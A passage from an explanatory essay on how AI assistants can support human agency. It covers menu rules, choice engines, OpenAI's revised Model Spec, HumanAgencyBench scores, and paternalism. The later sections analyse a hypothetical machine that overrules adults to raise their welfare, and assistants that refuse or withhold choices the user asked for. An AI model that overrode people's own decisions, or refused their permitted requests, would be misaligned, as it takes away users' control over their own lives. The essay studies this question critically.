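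This rule is weak because a single acceptable life satisfies it. The second rule therefore protects what the person values on reflection. London and Heidari don't assume that people can put everything they value on one scale, so they compare lives goal by goal. Suppose someone rates three possible lives on career and family.

| Life | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Big-city lawyer | 8 | 3 |
| Country solicitor | 5 | 7 |
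| Country clerk | 4 | 6 |

Under London and Heidari's second rule, a machine that removes one of the person's best available lives must replace it with something at least as good on every count. The machine may remove the clerk's life, which is worse than the solicitor's on both counts. It may not remove the solicitor's life, even if it raises the lawyer's career score to 10 in exchange. A machine that added up the scores would make that exchange, because a total of 13 is higher than 12.

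The two rules work well for the night cashier. If he learns the combination to the safe, he loses his quiet nights and gets nothing as good in return, so giving it to him breaks the second rule. The rules offer less protection to people facing long menus of options. Adding wasteful health plans breaks neither rule, even if most employees then choose badly, because it removes no life that was previously available. The rules cover only what people could do before they choose, so they don't account for mistakes in choosing.

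London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A voice-controlled speaker lets its owner play music without reaching for a phone. This adds an option, but for most people it doesn't advance anything they care about much. London and Heidari count a benefit as meaningful only if it improves someone's basic capabilities or the best lives open to them, a distinction that empowerment doesn't capture.

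London and Heidari offer the framework as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They did not intend it to run inside a machine, and they expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries to automate it. Heitzig and Potham explain that they chose a different approach because a machine using the framework would need a deep understanding of what situations mean to people, and because even compiling the list of basic capabilities is difficult.

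### Choice engines and menus that leave things out

Defaults and shorter menus need less theory than a list of capabilities. In *Brave New World?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help consumers choose products and that the law might authorise or even require. They would correct for missing information and for biases that lead people to make choices that leave them worse off later. Sunstein wants people to keep a great deal of freedom to choose because they care about different things.

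In the pension example, a choice engine could show each employee the funds most likely to suit them and leave the other funds available. If people used it, this would combine most of B's welfare with all of A's empowerment. But Oregon's school employees largely avoided the recommendations of similar software. A default reaches people who ignore advice, but it does more damage if it is wrong. Sunstein warns that choice engines may be biased and that self-interested companies could use them to exploit consumers, so he wants legal safeguards against manipulation.

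A menu can help people most by leaving out an option they would probably like. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who has three routes to choose from. She would rank them 1, 2, 3 if she knew all the facts, but when she chooses alone, she mistakes route 2 for the best one time in ten and takes it. If a map app shows her only routes 1 and 3, she always takes route 1.

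An app that shared Alice's preferences would have shown her routes 1 and 2, and she would have kept confusing them. The actual app helps her more because it underrates route 2. This works only if the app's mistakes differ from hers and aren't too harmful.

The same menu can hurt other users. Suppose Bob's best route is 2, and he also finds it 90% of the time when choosing alone. An app that always hides route 2 reduces his success rate to zero. If 95% of users are like Alice and 5% are like Bob, the app raises the overall success rate from 90% to 95% but makes every user like Bob worse off.

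Song and colleagues therefore distinguish total welfare from "uplift", a minimum standard that requires every type of user to do better than they would alone. They prove that the menu-maker that produces the highest total welfare never varies its ranking at random, but that in some cases a menu-maker can achieve uplift only by doing so. These results are mathematical, and an app would need to know what mistakes its users make to apply them. A button that shows all the routes would be a simpler way to protect Bob, provided he noticed it.

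### Human agency in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies already combine these aims, though mostly in words instead of formulas. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

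According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is closer to Sen's idea of capability than to channel capacity, since having more options doesn't help people understand them. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected, so it covers some of what a welfare term would.

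OpenAI doesn't give the values numerical weights. The firm boundaries work like limits, while much of the rest is defaults that users can change, including the new guidance on agency. Within the boundaries, the model has to use judgement. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who wants help comparing job offers and said earlier that they wanted predictable hours. The model may assume that they still do, but it must make the assumption visible so that the user can correct it.

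OpenAI does not give its models a general welfare objective. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. It still decides some of those questions in advance, because it has to choose the models' boundaries and defaults.

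The Spec also covers people who want to limit themselves. In an example reported in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. When they later ask for a chocolate lava cake, the model checks whether they want to make an exception and orders the cake if they do. It doesn't check when they order cupcakes for their child's class.

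In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, at least by making it a real nuisance to override their earlier instruction. The savings accounts in the Philippines were binding in this way, because customers could not withdraw their money just by confirming that they wanted to. OpenAI's rule is safer for someone who made the original request rashly, but it offers little protection to people whose problem is that they always say yes.

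### What HumanAgencyBench measures

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI assistants support human agency in practice. They define agency as people's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. For each of six behaviours, they used a language model to write 500 messages from imaginary users. Another language model marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores of 25 assistants.

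| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to a user who asks the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
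| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

No company's assistants did best at everything. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on accepting unusual values, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Anthropic's also scored highest on leaving important decisions to users, at 59.5%, while xAI's scored 17.8%. Newer models were not consistently better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But several of the newest models tested scored above 60% on clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%.

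To check the automated marking, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to assess 900 of the replies. The marking model agreed moderately well with the average human score, and better than individual people agreed with one another. The low agreement among people suggests they have different ideas of what supports agency. The tested models date from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

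HumanAgencyBench tests isolated replies and doesn't measure whether anyone gained control or lived better. Some of its standards also depend on a view of what is good for people. A tired user who asks an assistant to choose between two jobs loses an option if it refuses. In *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (2014), Sunstein argues that making people choose when they would rather not is likely to be paternalistic. He suggests asking people whether they want to choose or accept a default. The benchmark would mark down an assistant that simply supplied the default, at least for a decision as important as quitting a job. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise such disagreements and advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

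### Whether a welfare term brings back the problem of learning values

Empowerment appealed to Cannell and others because a machine could pursue it without learning what people value. Adding welfare seems to give up that advantage. Heitzig and Potham avoid relying on people's actual goals because goals change, behaviour often fails to reveal them, and predictions of them are always uncertain. Their working hypothesis is that a machine can be safe and useful without knowing anyone's goals. A machine with a mistaken model of welfare could do worse than one with no model, as the assistant with the wrong list of goals did when it pushed blocks onto the correct goal.

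One reply is that the added terms require much less than a full theory of value. Hardly anyone wants to be burned, starved or bankrupted, so a machine can learn to avoid these harms without knowing whether a person would rather be a lawyer or a monk. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) offers some evidence of broad agreement on how AI should behave. It reports that more than 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and that OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. But people can agree with most of the document and still disagree about the hardest cases.

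People stop agreeing about grave harms when avoiding one means giving up something else they value. Most people think an early death is bad, but they disagree about whether a terminally ill patient may choose one. They also disagree about whether some conditions, such as disabilities, are harms at all. Nearly everyone values both safety and privacy, but London and Heidari point out that an old man may prefer to live unwatched while his daughter would prefer to install a monitor. A list of grave harms doesn't settle whose preference should prevail.

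Keeping some weight on empowerment can reduce the damage from mistakes about welfare. Suppose the employer's welfare estimates are right for most employees, but it has misjudged some of them completely. Those employees get a welfare of only 2 under policy C, because both funds are wrong for them. Under policy B they can reject the default and find something better, which gives them 7. If the employer has misjudged a fraction m of its employees, average welfare is

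C: 9(1 − m) + 2m = 9 − 7m

B: 8(1 − m) + 7m = 8 − m

B is better whenever m is above one-sixth, even if the employer places no separate value on freedom. So although uncertainty about values is a difficulty for the welfare term, it is also a reason to keep an empowerment term. The calculation assumes that people notice the mistake and can correct it, so it doesn't cover people who have adapted to a bad life or who trust the default too much.

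### Whether it licenses paternalism

Policy C has the highest welfare score, and a machine that gave welfare enough weight would choose it. Critics of paternalism object even if the machine is right, because the employees are adults and the money is theirs. The objection gets stronger as machines get better at predicting what is good for people, because a more accurate machine could raise people's welfare by overruling them in more cases.

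London and Heidari allow paternalism in rare cases. Their example is a man who is so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto the downtown train when he means to go uptown. His friend pulls him off. They think the friend is justified because four conditions hold:

- The friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed.
- The man is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
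- There is no time to tell him.
- Pulling him off the train does less harm than letting him travel the wrong way.

The third condition rules out most paternalism by chatbots, because they can nearly always tell users what they have missed. It still allows a car to brake when its driver is distracted. The first condition is also demanding. London and Heidari expect helpers to be overconfident about what other people value, so they want paternalism kept to a minimum. OpenAI's updated Spec similarly allows a model to point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but the model's prediction that the user would change their mind does not count as the user's decision.

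Limits that people set for themselves are easier to defend. Someone who knows they send regrettable messages when drunk can install software that makes them solve a maths problem first. An older person who worries about fraud can have a machine disconnect suspicious calls. London and Heidari think such systems are acceptable because the user asks for the restriction to prevent a particular mistake, and because it is limited in time and scope. The machine enforces the person's own judgement, and its designers don't need a general theory of wellbeing.

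This defence covers only people who foresee the problem and ask for help. As with the gym contracts, people can request a limit without having thought about it. Some people will never ask, including small children and employees who don't realise that their insurance plan is wasteful. People also can't protect themselves individually from a social pressure that depends on what everyone else does.

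Self-chosen limits also don't settle which of a person's judgements should count when they conflict. The user who banned sweets on Monday may want cake on Friday, and either request could be the considered one. A waiting period would help if the craving passed within the hour. If the user still wanted the cake the next day, the machine would need another reason to refuse, and there probably isn't one for a single cake.
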